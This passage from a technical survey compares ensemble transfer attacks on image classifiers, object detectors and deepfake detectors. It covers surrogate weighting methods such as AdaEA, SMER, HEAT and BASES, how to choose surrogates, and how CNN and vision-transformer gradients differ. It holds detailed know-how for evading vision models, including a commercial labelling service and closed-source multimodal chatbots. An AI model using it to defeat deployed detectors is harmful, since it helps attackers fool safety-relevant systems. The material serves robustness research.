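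Their example is $\sin(x^2)$. Its slope is zero at $x=0$, where the second derivative is 2, and at $x\approx1.25$, where the second derivative is about −6.3. An attack that only minimises the slope cannot distinguish these points.

This objection is weak against CWA because Chen and colleagues define flatness by the Hessian, which corresponds to the second-derivative part of the bound. Fan and colleagues' attack, TPA, also looks for a flat region, since it penalises large gradients at random points around the adversarial image. The dispute is therefore partly about the definition of "flat".

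The remaining question is whether flatness is enough, and the bound cannot settle it. The bound assumes a small perturbation, but a budget of 16/255 on 150,528 pixel values allows a squared length of up to 593, which multiplies both derivative terms. An upper bound that loose cannot show that sharply curved examples transfer badly. Fan and colleagues make a stronger argument when they cite research on network training, where flat optima do not always generalise better. This weakens the analogy behind SAM-based attacks.

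The evidence that flatter optima transfer better is mostly experimental. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compared several attacks on Inception v3 and measured how much the loss varied around each adversarial image. Transfer had a correlation of −1 with this variation and −0.87 with the slope of the loss. But attacks that find flatter regions also differ in other ways, so a correlation across methods cannot show that flatness causes better transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) also reports that flatter optima transfer better, and lists the lack of a theory as a limitation.

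Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, give a theory that supports much of the objection. Their bound on the loss over possible targets adds together the loss on the surrogates, the sharpness around the adversarial image and a measure of how far the surrogates differ from the targets. A flat optimum therefore guarantees transfer only if the surrogates are close to the targets. Their attack, DRAP, corrects a gap in RAP, their group's earlier method, which sought flatness but did not address the choice of surrogates. DRAP uses surrogates with varied weaknesses and computes a separate reverse step for each.

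Chen and colleagues also tested RAP in their main experiment. It succeeded 51.1% of the time on the adversarially trained targets, compared with 37.2% for MI-FGSM, so seeking flatness seems to help. But RAP did worse than MI-CWA on all 31 targets, despite using 170 times as many gradients.

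## Setting each model's weight

CWA gives every surrogate the same influence by rescaling all their gradients to the same length. Other methods adjust the weights for each image, often at every step. The simplest correct for differences in the size of the surrogates' losses, while others estimate which surrogates' gradients will transfer best. BASES sends a few trial images to the target model and adjusts the weights based on its outputs.

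### When one loss is much larger than the others

Losses differ most in size between object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. Nearly all classifiers train on cross-entropy, but each detector design has its own training loss. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, ran targeted attacks on two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and found YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times larger than Faster R-CNN's. With equal weights and a perturbation budget of 10, the attack succeeded on 91.5% of images against YOLOv3 but only 27.9% against Faster R-CNN.

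Their remedy is to divide the average loss by each surrogate's own loss on the clean image:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{J_k}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} J_j$$

If the two losses are 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.5 and 30.5, and both weighted losses start at 30.5. Balancing the losses raised the success rate on Faster R-CNN to 71.1% and lowered it on YOLOv3 to 85.7%. The table gives the average success rate on five hidden detectors. The last two columns show results when the attacker also adjusts the weights using up to five queries to the target, as BASES does.

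| Budget | Equal weights | Balanced | Equal weights, then queries | Balanced, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8% | 27.9% | 24.2% | 48.7% |
| 20 | 17.1% | 43.0% | 38.7% | 67.3% |
| 30 | 19.1% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 76.1% |

Balancing more than doubled success at every budget without adding a model or using information from the target. But the equal-weight attack was close to an attack with YOLOv3 as the only surrogate, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Cai and colleagues found that balancing mattered less in semantic segmentation, where networks label every pixel and their losses have similar sizes.

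Classifiers' losses can also drift apart during an untargeted attack, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, attacked four vision transformers with equal weights. Visformer-S had the largest loss, and the attack fooled it on nearly every image, but it fooled ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B-Dis less than 80% of the time. They recompute the weights at every step:

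$$w_k = \frac{J_k^{-b}}{\sum_j J_j^{-b}}$$

Here $b$ sets the strength of the correction. The published formula also contains the largest loss, but it cancels. When network A still gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and network B gives it 0.1, plain loss fusion weights B over A nine to one. With $b=1$, the corrected attack puts 2.4 times as much weight on A.

The same rule would harm a targeted attack. If two networks gave the chosen label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the rule would put 4.4 times as much weight on the first, which already predicts that label. Cai and colleagues avoid this by using the clean image to fix the weights.

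An alternative that suits both kinds of attack is to give more weight to whichever surrogate is hardest to fool. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, choose the perturbation to minimise a weighted attack loss while a second optimiser chooses the weights to maximise it. A penalty of strength $\gamma$ pulls the weights back towards equality. If $F_k$ is surrogate $k$'s attack loss, which is low when the attack succeeds, and $\bar F$ is the average, the best weights for a given image are

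$$w_k = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{F_k - \bar F}{\gamma}$$

as long as none of them is negative. With losses of 0.2 and 1.2 and $\gamma = 2$, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Without the penalty, all the weight would go to one surrogate, which makes the optimisation unstable. This method helps to fool every surrogate, but the hardest surrogate may not resemble the target.

### Weights from how well each perturbation transfers

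AdaEA uses transfer between the surrogates as a test. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, a different group from the one behind CWA, give more weight to surrogates whose own perturbations fool the others. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. For each surrogate $i$, compute its gradient $g_i$ and make a trial image, $x_t + \alpha\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$.
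2. Run every surrogate $k$ on every trial image and record its loss, $s_{k,i}$.
3. Score each surrogate by $\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k\ne i} \frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}$.
4. Apply a softmax to the scores to get the weights, and use them to fuse the logits.

The ratio in the third line compares the damage that surrogate $i$'s step does to model $k$ with the damage that $k$'s own step does. Because the constant $\beta$ is 10, a surrogate with an average ratio of 0.5 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with an average ratio of 0.4. With four surrogates, evaluating the trial images takes 16 extra forward passes per step but no extra gradient computations.

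The ratios use total losses instead of increases in loss, so the weights probably even out as the attack proceeds. Suppose model $k$'s own step adds 1 to its loss, and the steps of two other surrogates add 0.5 and 0.2 to that same loss. If the loss starts near zero, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.2, and the two surrogates' weights differ by a factor of 20. Once the loss has reached 10, the ratios are 0.95 and 0.93, and the weights differ by a factor of only 1.3.

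AdaEA then filters the combined gradient. At each pixel, it treats each surrogate's gradient as a vector of three values, one per colour channel, and averages the cosine similarity between these vectors over all pairs of surrogates. Where the average is −0.3 or lower, it sets the combined gradient to zero, so a plain sign step leaves that pixel unchanged.

The effect of this threshold depends on the number of surrogates. With two, the filter removes every pixel where the vectors are more than about 107 degrees apart. With four, the average cosine cannot fall below −1/3, so the filter removes only pixels where the four directions almost cancel. If the directions are unrelated, it removes about 3.5% of pixels. If each gradient pushes all three channels equally, it removes up to 37.5%, because the directions cancel whenever they split two against two. Chen and colleagues tuned the threshold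 with two surrogates and then used it with four.

Their main tests used two small CNNs and two small vision transformers as surrogates, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of I-FGSM. The component tests on CIFAR-10 gave these average success rates on hidden models:

| Attack | CNN targets | Transformer targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 30.0% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Adaptive weights only | 39.5% | 40.2% | 39.8% |
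| Filter only | 38.3% | 47.6% | 42.4% |
| Both | 40.9% | 49.7% | 44.8% |

The two parts overlap heavily. The weights gain 12.5 points by themselves but add only 2.4 to an attack that already has the filter.

The advantage also shrinks on harder data. Across eight hidden models, AdaEA raised the attack success rate from 26.6% to 45.1% on CIFAR-10, from 63.8% to 71.1% on CIFAR-100, and from 46.4% to 49.4% on ImageNet. The ImageNet gain was one percentage point on CNNs and five on transformers. SVRE did little better than equal weights in these tests, but it ran with only four trial steps, a quarter of what Xiong and colleagues recommend for four surrogates.

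### Weights learned from the surrogates' own loss

SMER keeps SVRE's trial steps on single surrogates, without the correction, and adjusts the weights after each one, which Tang and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning. Each trial step works like this:

1. Take the next surrogate $m$ from a random order that covers all of them before repeating. Multiply its logits by its weight $w_m$ and compute the gradient of the cross-entropy.
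2. Divide the gradient by the sum of its absolute values and add it to an inner running total.
3. Compute the reward, $R = J\big(\sum_k w_k\, l_k(\tilde x), y\big)$, and change all the weights to increase it.
4. Move the copy $\tilde x$ along the sign of the inner total.

The reward is the loss of the surrogates' own weighted ensemble. It includes no hidden model, so it cannot measure transfer directly. The attacker can also differentiate it, which makes the procedure ordinary gradient ascent on the weights. Writing $q$ for the softmax of the weighted logits, the derivative is

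$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial w_k} = \sum_c q_c\, l_{k,c} - l_{k,y}$$

This derivative is positive when network $k$'s logit for the true label is below the $q$-weighted average of its logits, so weight moves towards networks that the attack has already fooled. With two labels, equal weights, and margins of 2.2 for network A (still right) and −2.2 for network B (already wrong), the derivatives are −1.1 for A and +1.1 for B. Cao and colleagues try to correct this imbalance.

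In the published algorithm, however, the weights have little effect. The first step multiplies a network's logits by its weight, which is the same as changing its temperature, and the second step removes any change in the gradient's overall size. A larger weight therefore changes only how much each wrong label contributes to that network's gradient, not how much influence the network has relative to the others.

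SMER's results are still strong. The next table shows untargeted attack success with MI-FGSM and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The first three rows use four CNN surrogates, and the last two rows use two CNNs and two vision transformers.

| Targets | Equal weights | SVRE | AdaEA | SMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 adversarially trained networks | 44.0% | 54.2% | 37.0% | 62.1% |
| 6 defences that alter the input | 55.6% | 65.4% | 64.0% | 81.6% |
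| 3 robust transformers | 52.9% | 60.4% | 52.0% | 64.6% |
| 5 ordinary CNNs | 81.8% | 85.4% | 82.4% | 90.8% |
| 6 ordinary transformers | 78.5% | 74.8% | 82.4% | 88.4% |

In a targeted test with a stronger base attack, SMER made the adversarially trained networks output the chosen label 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for equal weights and 5.1% for SVRE.

The ablation does not show how much of this gain comes from the weights, because Tang and colleagues never test one-at-a-time steps without the weight updates. They start with fused logits, add the weight updates, and then add the one-at-a-time steps, and success rises each time. The order of updates seems the more likely source of most of the gain. A random order beat a fixed one by about five points, and with four surrogates each outer step uses 16 gradients, four times as many as the equal-weight average.

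### A shared direction from singular value decomposition

HEAT starts by looking for a direction that the surrogates' gradients have in common. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability*, stack the gradients as the rows of a matrix $G$ and apply a singular value decomposition:

$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

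Each $v_i$ is a direction in pixel space, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the gradients extend along it. HEAT keeps the strongest directions until their singular values add up to 70% of the total, then sums them, weighted by $\sigma_i$. It takes a trial step along the sign of this sum and computes every surrogate's gradient at the trial image. The real step follows a weighted sum of those gradients.

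If gradients are as dissimilar as Yang and colleagues measured, they share very little direction. For four gradients of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.006, the strongest direction is their equal-weight average, which accounts for 25.2% of the sum of the singular values, compared with 24.9% for each of the other three directions. To reach 70%, HEAT has to include two of those three, which describe differences between the surrogates.

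The decomposition also doesn't determine the sign of each $v_i$. Both $v_i$ and $-v_i$ fit the gradients equally well, but if one raises the loss, the other lowers it, and the published algorithm doesn't specify which to use. This may do little harm, because HEAT uses the trial image only to compute gradients, so a step in the wrong direction would resemble the reverse step in sharpness-aware minimisation.

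Each surrogate's weight is the product of two numbers. The first is similar to AdaEA's score but uses the logarithm of the other models' losses. That logarithm is negative whenever a network gives the true label a probability above 37%, as most networks do early in an attack. If two surrogates' steps leave the other models with losses of 0.5 and 0.1, and the denominators are equal, the normalised weights are 0.23 and 0.77. The less effective step therefore gets the larger weight.

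The second number combines the surrogate's loss at the trial image with the similarity of its gradient to the other surrogates' gradients. Ma and colleagues intend similar gradients to count for more, but their formula divides by the similarity. They then convert each surrogate's share $s$ of the total into $-s\log s$ and give the surrogate more weight when this value is small, reasoning that a dominant surrogate has low entropy. But $-s\log s$ increases with $s$ until $s$ reaches 37%, and the average share among four surrogates is 25%. Unless a rescaling step changes the shares, a slightly larger share therefore usually lowers the surrogate's weight.

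HEAT nevertheless did better in the experiments. With the same surrogates as AdaEA's main tests and a budget of 8/255, its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 40.3%, compared with 32.3% for AdaEA and 13.0% for equal weights. On ImageNet, the figures were 44.1%, 38.3% and 18.4%. In the CIFAR-10 ablation, the decomposition alone raised success from 13.0% to 31.7%, and all the weighting added another 8.6 points. Given the problems above, the gain from the decomposition may come partly from computing gradients away from the current image.

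The baselines are a bigger concern. Chen and colleagues reported 46.4% for equal weights on ImageNet, which is more than twice Ma and colleagues' figure for equal weights and higher than their result for HEAT, although both groups used the same four surrogate architectures, eight target architectures and budget. The main visible difference is the step schedule, which was 20 steps of 2/255 in AdaEA's tests and ten steps of 0.8/255 in HEAT's. The images and trained weights may also have differed. Cao and colleagues found that their equal-weight attack had not converged with the usual small steps, and that larger steps improved transfer. Some of the reported gains from adaptive weights may therefore be gains over a poorly tuned average, so tests under common settings, such as Wang and colleagues' benchmark, are more informative than either set of original results.

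### Weights from the target's answers

BASES chooses the weights by testing them on the target model. The attacker sees the target's scores for each label but not its parameters or gradients. They start by weighting the surrogates equally, run ten attack steps on the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses and send the resulting image to the target. If the attack fails, they choose one surrogate and make two new images, one with its weight slightly higher and one with it slightly lower. They send both to the target, keep the weights that work better and move on to the next surrogate, stopping after a success or 50 queries.

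This search is cheap because it covers only 20 numbers, one per surrogate. TREMBA, an earlier method, searches 1,568 numbers that control a trained perturbation generator, and GFCS follows one surrogate's gradient per query and has a 1,000-dimensional search space. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, targeted attacks with a budget of 16 gave these success rates and average numbers of queries:

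| Target | BASES | TREMBA | GFCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.9%, 3.0 | 89.2%, 92 | 89.1%, 101 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.4%, 1.8 | 90.5%, 70 | 95.2%, 76 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.7%, 1.8 | 85.1%, 100 | 92.9%, 86 |

The comparison with TREMBA favours BASES because TREMBA's generator used only four surrogates, but GFCS used the same 20 as BASES. In untargeted attacks, BASES needed 1.2 queries on average and succeeded at least 99.8% of the time. Against Google's commercial image-labelling service, it changed the top label on 91 of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries with a budget of 12.

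The attack needs 1.8 queries on average, so the first image, made with equal weights and no feedback, often works. It succeeded 75.5% of the time on DenseNet-121. In a smaller test of 100 images on VGG-19, it succeeded 54% of the time, and success rose to 96% after 50 queries.

The smaller test also varied the number of surrogates. Success reached 100% on DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50 with 20 surrogates, and 98% on DenseNet-121 with ten. With four, all three targets were hard to attack, although success rose quickly as the attacker sent more queries. Making one image took about 2.4 seconds with four surrogates, 9.6 with ten and 18 with 20.

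With 20 surrogates, each weight starts at 0.05 and changes by 0.005 at a time. Fifty queries allow about 24 changes, roughly one per surrogate, so most weights end up within about 10% of where they started. The queries also help in ways other than improving the weights. The algorithm seems to continue from the best perturbation so far, which would give each new image ten more attack steps, and the attack counts as a success if any one of up to 50 images works. The experiments do not include a version with fixed equal weights and the same extra steps and attempts, so they cannot show how much the weights themselves contribute.

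### Why good weights depend on the target

A small step makes clear what an attacker would need to know. Suppose that the surrogates' gradients have length one and are nearly at right angles, and let $s_k$ be the cosine between the target's gradient and surrogate $k$'s. The cosine between the weighted average and the target's gradient is then

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}}$$

The ideal weight for surrogate $k$ is proportional to $s_k$, that surrogate's similarity to the target, which a pure transfer attacker cannot measure. AdaEA, SMER and HEAT instead use quantities computed from the surrogates alone, such as how well adversarial examples made on one surrogate fool the others. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, a recent paper on attacking commercial chatbots, also updates its weights from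 its surrogates' own scores.

Giving more weight to the surrogate that seems closest to the target can do more harm if the guess is wrong than good if it is right. Suppose an attacker has four surrogates, and the target's gradient has a cosine of 0.04 with that of one close relative and 0.01 with those of the other three. Equal weights give the combined gradient a cosine of 0.035 with the target's, and the ideal weights, in the ratio 4:1:1:1, give 0.044. If the target is instead a relative of a different surrogate, those same 4:1:1:1 weights give only 0.023. In this example, the attacker has to pick the right relative about 58% of the time to do better on average than with equal weights.

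There is also direct evidence that the best weights vary. The supplement to *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* plots targets' losses for every mixture of three surrogates, and an arbitrary mixture often fails. Chen and colleagues found that concentrating AdaEA's weights more, by raising $\beta$, improved transfer to transformers but reduced transfer to CNNs. They chose the $\beta$ with the best average over the same hidden models they used to evaluate the attack, so the tuning used a little information about the targets.

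Agreement between surrogates is a reasonable stand-in for agreement with the target when the target relates to them roughly as they relate to one another. It should fail when the target belongs to a family that the surrogates lack. In the AdaEA paper's tests on CIFAR-10, using two CNNs and two transformers as surrogates, the method raised success on hidden transformers from 24.4% to 51.0%. With three CNNs, it raised success only from 10.8% to 13.6%. With three transformers, success on hidden CNNs was 36.7% with equal weights and 36.5% with AdaEA.

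AdaEA should also fail when several surrogates are closely related. Adversarial examples made on one ResNet usually fool other ResNets more easily than they fool a transformer, so AdaEA would tend to score three ResNets highly whatever the target is. That helps if the target is another ResNet but hurts if it is a transformer. Defended targets may cause similar trouble, since AdaEA got 37.0% on the adversarially trained networks in Tang and colleagues' tests, compared with 44.0% for equal weights.

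Tuning the weights with feedback from a similar model doesn't always work either. In another BASES experiment, the attacker searched for weights using VGG-19's outputs, saved the images and tried them in order on six other networks. The images fooled five of the networks almost every time. On the sixth, the transformer ViT-L-16, the success rate rose from 18% with the first image to only 63% by the last, even though one of the 20 surrogates was a smaller transformer of the same design.

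An attacker who cannot query the target to find good weights can use several sets of weights instead of one. *SEP-Attack* (2026), which targets models that process text, generates many random weight vectors and selects a varied subset with a determinantal point process, a method of sampling items that differ from one another. It uses all the weightings in the subset, so the attack doesn't depend on any single one suiting the target.

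## Choosing the models and mixing convolutional networks with vision transformers

Weighting only changes how much each surrogate influences the attack. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design also has to choose the surrogates. Public libraries offer dozens of pretrained ImageNet classifiers, and choosing four of them well can matter more than how the attack combines them.

### Four networks from one family or from four

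Yang and colleagues (2025) ran MI-FGSM with equal-weight averaging on five sets of four CNNs. Four sets each came from a single family: VGGs, which are plain stacks of layers; ResNets, which add each block's input to its output; DenseNets, which pass every layer's output to all later layers in a block; and dual path networks (DPNs), which combine the ResNet and DenseNet designs. The fifth set took one network from each family. The eight targets were VGG-19, DenseNet-121, two vision transformers and four defences.

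| Surrogates | All eight targets | Two transformers and four defences |
|---|---|---|
| Four VGGs | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| Four DPNs | 73.0% | 67.4% |
| Four ResNets | 73.3% | 65.6% |
| Four DenseNets | 76.5% | 69.9% |
| One from each family | 78.5% | 71.9% |

The right-hand column leaves out VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 because each is also a surrogate in its own family's set, where the attack fooled it 99.9% of the time. The mixture beats the best single family by two points with or without these two models. With TIM as the base attack, the lead is 1.6 points.

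Two points is small compared with the 11 points that separate the DenseNets from the VGGs. But an attacker rarely knows in advance which family is best. The four single-family sets average 72.1%, so the mixture scores 6.4 points higher than a randomly picked family would on average. Among CNNs, mixing seems to help mainly by reducing the risk of choosing a weak family.

The choice of surrogate networks can matter far more than that. In another experiment on the same eight targets, the same plain-average attack reached only 45.2%, apparently with three Inception-type networks and a ResNet-152, the set that older papers use. On that set, SVRE raised success to 56.4% and SMER to 56.0%. Switching to the mixed set improved the plain average about three times as much as SVRE did. The Inception networks take larger images and were trained with older recipes, either of which could weaken their transfer,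 so architecture family alone may not explain the gap.

### Selecting surrogates by gradient similarity

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, replace intuition with a measurement. They design camouflage for a simulated car that hides it from object detectors, and they choose their surrogate detectors greedily:

1. Compute every candidate's gradient on a sample of images, and average the cosine similarity for each pair of candidates.
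2. Start with the pair that has the lowest similarity.
3. For each remaining candidate, find its highest similarity to any detector already in the set. Add the candidate for which this number is lowest.
4. Repeat until the set is large enough.

The procedure picked two CNN-based detectors, YOLOv3 and ConvNeXt, and two transformer-based ones, Swin-T and ViTDet. In the ablation, adversarial examples made with two closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred far worse than those made with more varied pairs. Transfer improved with each surrogate added from two to four. Adding a fifth, RTMDet, made almost no difference, which Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute to the existing surrogates already covering its gradient.

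The selection rule doesn't quite match the reasoning behind it. They argue that surrogates should be neither so similar that they add nothing new nor so different that their gradients conflict, but the algorithm always picks the least similar candidate, however low the similarity. One of their own results is also evidence against picking the least similar model. As a single surrogate, Swin-T transferred better to CNN-based detectors than YOLOv3 did, which they attribute to Swin-T's higher gradient similarity to those detectors.

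So an attacker wants surrogates that differ from each other but resemble the target, and the greedy rule measures only how they differ from each other. To see the trade-off, suppose an attacker averages three surrogate gradients that have length one, are at right angles to each other, and each have a cosine of 0.02 with the target's gradient. Their average has a cosine of 0.035 with it. The table shows how adding a fourth surrogate changes this cosine.

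| Fourth surrogate | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to the other three, as close to the target as they are | 0.040 |
| Cosine of 0.5 with one of the three, as close to the target as they are | 0.036 |
| Unrelated to the other three and to the target | 0.030 |

The near-copy still helps slightly. The third option is as different from the other surrogates as the second is similar to one of them, and it makes the attack worse. More generally, suppose $K$ surrogates each have a cosine of $s$ with the target, and the attacker adds another at right angles to them with a cosine of $s'$. The average improves only if

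$$\frac{s'}{s} > \sqrt{K(K+1)} - K$$

The right-hand side is 0.41 for one existing surrogate, 0.46 for three, and approaches 0.5 as $K$ grows. A new surrogate therefore has to be at least about half as close to the target as the existing ones to be worth including at equal weight. An unusual network with a poor gradient would easily pass the greedy test but fail this one. The candidates in the camouflage study were all competent detectors, which may be why the greedy rule worked there.

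Yang and colleagues suggest testing strength by attacking several different sets of surrogates and keeping the set whose images transfer best between surrogates. When they repeated a three-surrogate attack ten times, the success rate on each of four targets had a standard deviation between 0.5 and 1 point. If those runs used different sets of three, as they suggest, choosing carefully within such a small pool would have gained little.

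### What a surrogate should share with its target

The best evidence on what makes a surrogate resemble a target comes from deepfake detectors, which classify a face image as real or manipulated. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones (three CNNs and three transformers), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of training images. They made adversarial images on each detector, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested them on the other 59, for 3,540 source-target pairs per attack.

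The researchers used two attacks. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that tries to fool the surrogate by any available means. CW-EOT minimises a margin loss averaged over random rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise, so its perturbations have to survive small changes to the image. The next table shows how many percentage points transfer rises when the two detectors share a property, with the other properties held fixed.

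| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| CNN or transformer family, with different backbones | 3.7 | 7.1 |

These effects are large compared with average transfer, which was only 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. With the attack built to transfer, how the networks were trained matters more than their architecture. Under both attacks, sharing only the broad family, CNN or transformer, matters much less than sharing the pretraining. Transfer from transformers to CNNs didn't differ significantly from transfer from CNNs to transformers.

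Experiments on ImageNet classifiers usually can't show how training data affects transfer, because nearly all the surrogates and targets were trained on the same images. If the effect also holds for these classifiers, the usual benchmark overestimates transfer to a private system trained on other images, and an attacker would benefit from varying the surrogates' training data as well as their architectures. Mamede and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and a detector with two labels is a simpler target than a classifier with 1,000, so the exact effect sizes may not carry over.

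In the same study, at least one image from a pool of surrogates fooled the target 64.5% of the time, even after excluding surrogates that shared the target's backbone or were trained on all of its manipulated images. That number is an upper bound, because the attacker would have to know which image works or send them all, and none of these attacks optimises one image against several surrogates. Still, it shows that different surrogates fool a target on different images, which is what an ensemble needs.

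### Surrogates that have had adversarial training

Adversarial training changes a surrogate's gradients so much that one adversarially trained network can replace several ordinary ones. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) ran MI-FGSM with a budget of 16/255 on two versions of ResNet-50 and tested the resulting examples on four ordinary targets: Inception v3, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B. Examples made on the ordinary version fooled the targets 44.0% of the time on average, and those made on the adversarially trained version 76.0%. On ViT-B/16, the rates were 34.9% and 82.3%. Another ResNet-50, trained against weaker perturbations of 2/255, averaged 82.1% across the four targets. This fits earlier findings that a little adversarial training helps transfer more than a lot.

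For comparison, the mixed set of four ordinary CNNs fooled ViT-B 59.2% of the time in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The difference is only suggestive, because the two tests use different images and step sizes, and Jiang and Chen also count images that the target would have mislabelled anyway. Still, a single well-chosen surrogate seems able to match four ordinary ones against a transformer.

Adversarially trained surrogates do not always have an advantage. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled the targets 83.9% of the time, compared with 29.1% and 24.9% for those made on two adversarially trained networks. One possible reason is that CIFAR-10 networks are usually trained against perturbations as large as the attack budget, so the attack can barely fool even the surrogate. ImageNet networks are usually trained against perturbations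 much smaller than the attack budget of 16/255.

Jiang and Chen mainly study input diversity, the random resizing and padding used in DIM. It raised the transfer success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the ResNet-50 was adversarially trained. They tentatively suggest that resizing always pushes the gradient off course, and that the benefit of averaging outweighs this only when the gradient is noisy enough. Adversarially trained networks have smoother gradients, with little noise to remove. An attacker with both kinds of surrogate might therefore do best by transforming the image only for the ordinary ones, but Jiang and Chen don't cover ensembles, so this remains untested.

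Adversarially trained surrogates should help most against targets that share their defence. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that attacks can transfer well between adversarially trained networks even when their architectures differ, while transfer between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network can be weak even when they share an architecture. Attacks also transfer between defences that clean the image first. Images made against one such defence fooled others 80.4% of the time on average, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255.

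This seems to conflict with Jiang and Chen, who found strong transfer from adversarially trained to ordinary networks, but their larger budget may have inflated success.

However, the CWA experiments suggested that such a surrogate may have little influence unless the attack rescales its small gradients.

### How a vision transformer processes an image

A CNN slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, over the image. Each layer combines only neighbouring positions, so it takes many layers to combine information from distant parts of the image.

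A vision transformer starts by cutting the image into squares. ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and multiplies the 768 pixel values in each patch by one learned matrix $E$, which gives a list of 768 numbers per patch. Each following layer then lets every patch gather information from all the others through attention. The network computes three vectors from each patch $i$, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and replaces the patch's contents with a weighted mix of all the values:

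$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt d)}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from patch $i$ to patch $j$. ViT-B/16 computes attention several times in parallel in each of its 12 layers. Attention connects every pair of patches, so a patch in one corner can affect a patch in the opposite corner from the first layer on.

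These designs shape the input gradient differently. In the transformer, the gradient for a patch's pixels is $E^\top h_i$, where $h_i$ is the gradient for that patch's 768-number embedding. Every patch's gradient is therefore a mixture of the same learned patterns, the rows of $E$, and it can change abruptly at the edges between patches. In a CNN, the gradient passes back through many small filters and through layers that skip or pool pixels. These steps tend to treat neighbouring pixels unequally and fill the gradient with fine detail.

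Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, measured this difference. They split gradients on ImageNet pictures into high frequencies, which vary from one pixel to the next, and low frequencies, which vary smoothly over larger areas. High frequencies carried 1.75 times as much energy as low frequencies in a ResNet-50's gradients, but only 0.88 times as much in a ViT-B/16's. Wang et al. connect this to earlier evidence that CNNs rely on local texture, while transformers rely more on overall shape. This would mean that much of the perturbation from an attack on a CNN is fine noise that has little effect on a transformer.

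With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled ResNet-101 on 90.4% of images but ViT-B/16 on only 29.3%. It fooled Swin-T, a transformer that works a little more like a CNN because it computes attention only within local windows, on 45.7%.

The Season attack tries to close this gap by treating the two frequency ranges separately. It blurs the gradient to get the low-frequency part and takes the remainder as the high-frequency part. It then weakens the high-frequency part everywhere except in the regions that matter least to the surrogate, and removes the component of the high-frequency perturbation that is parallel to the low-frequency one. This raised MI-FGSM's success on ViT-B/16 by 5.5 points, to 34.8%, but success on ResNet-101 was still 58 points higher. In a broader test with five CNN surrogates, two base attacks and two budgets, average gains over all targets ranged from −0.6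 to 3.6 points. Either the frequency mismatch explains only a small part of the gap, or Season corrects it poorly. The measurement also covers only one network from each family.

### Is it hard to average across the two families?

If CNN and ViT gradients differ this much, averaging them might produce a direction that suits neither. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing methods struggle with ensembles that mix the two. Its surrogates were two small CNNs, ResNet-18 and Inception v3, and two small transformers, ViT-T and DeiT-T, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives success rates with MI-FGSM as the base, including those of NAMEA, the paper's own method.

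| Attack | Nine ViTs | Eight CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 39.3% | 46.3% |
| SVRE | 37.1% | 51.5% |
| CWA | 40.3% | 44.3% |
| AdaEA | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| SMER | 48.4% | 54.3% |
| NAMEA | 58.7% | 63.2% |

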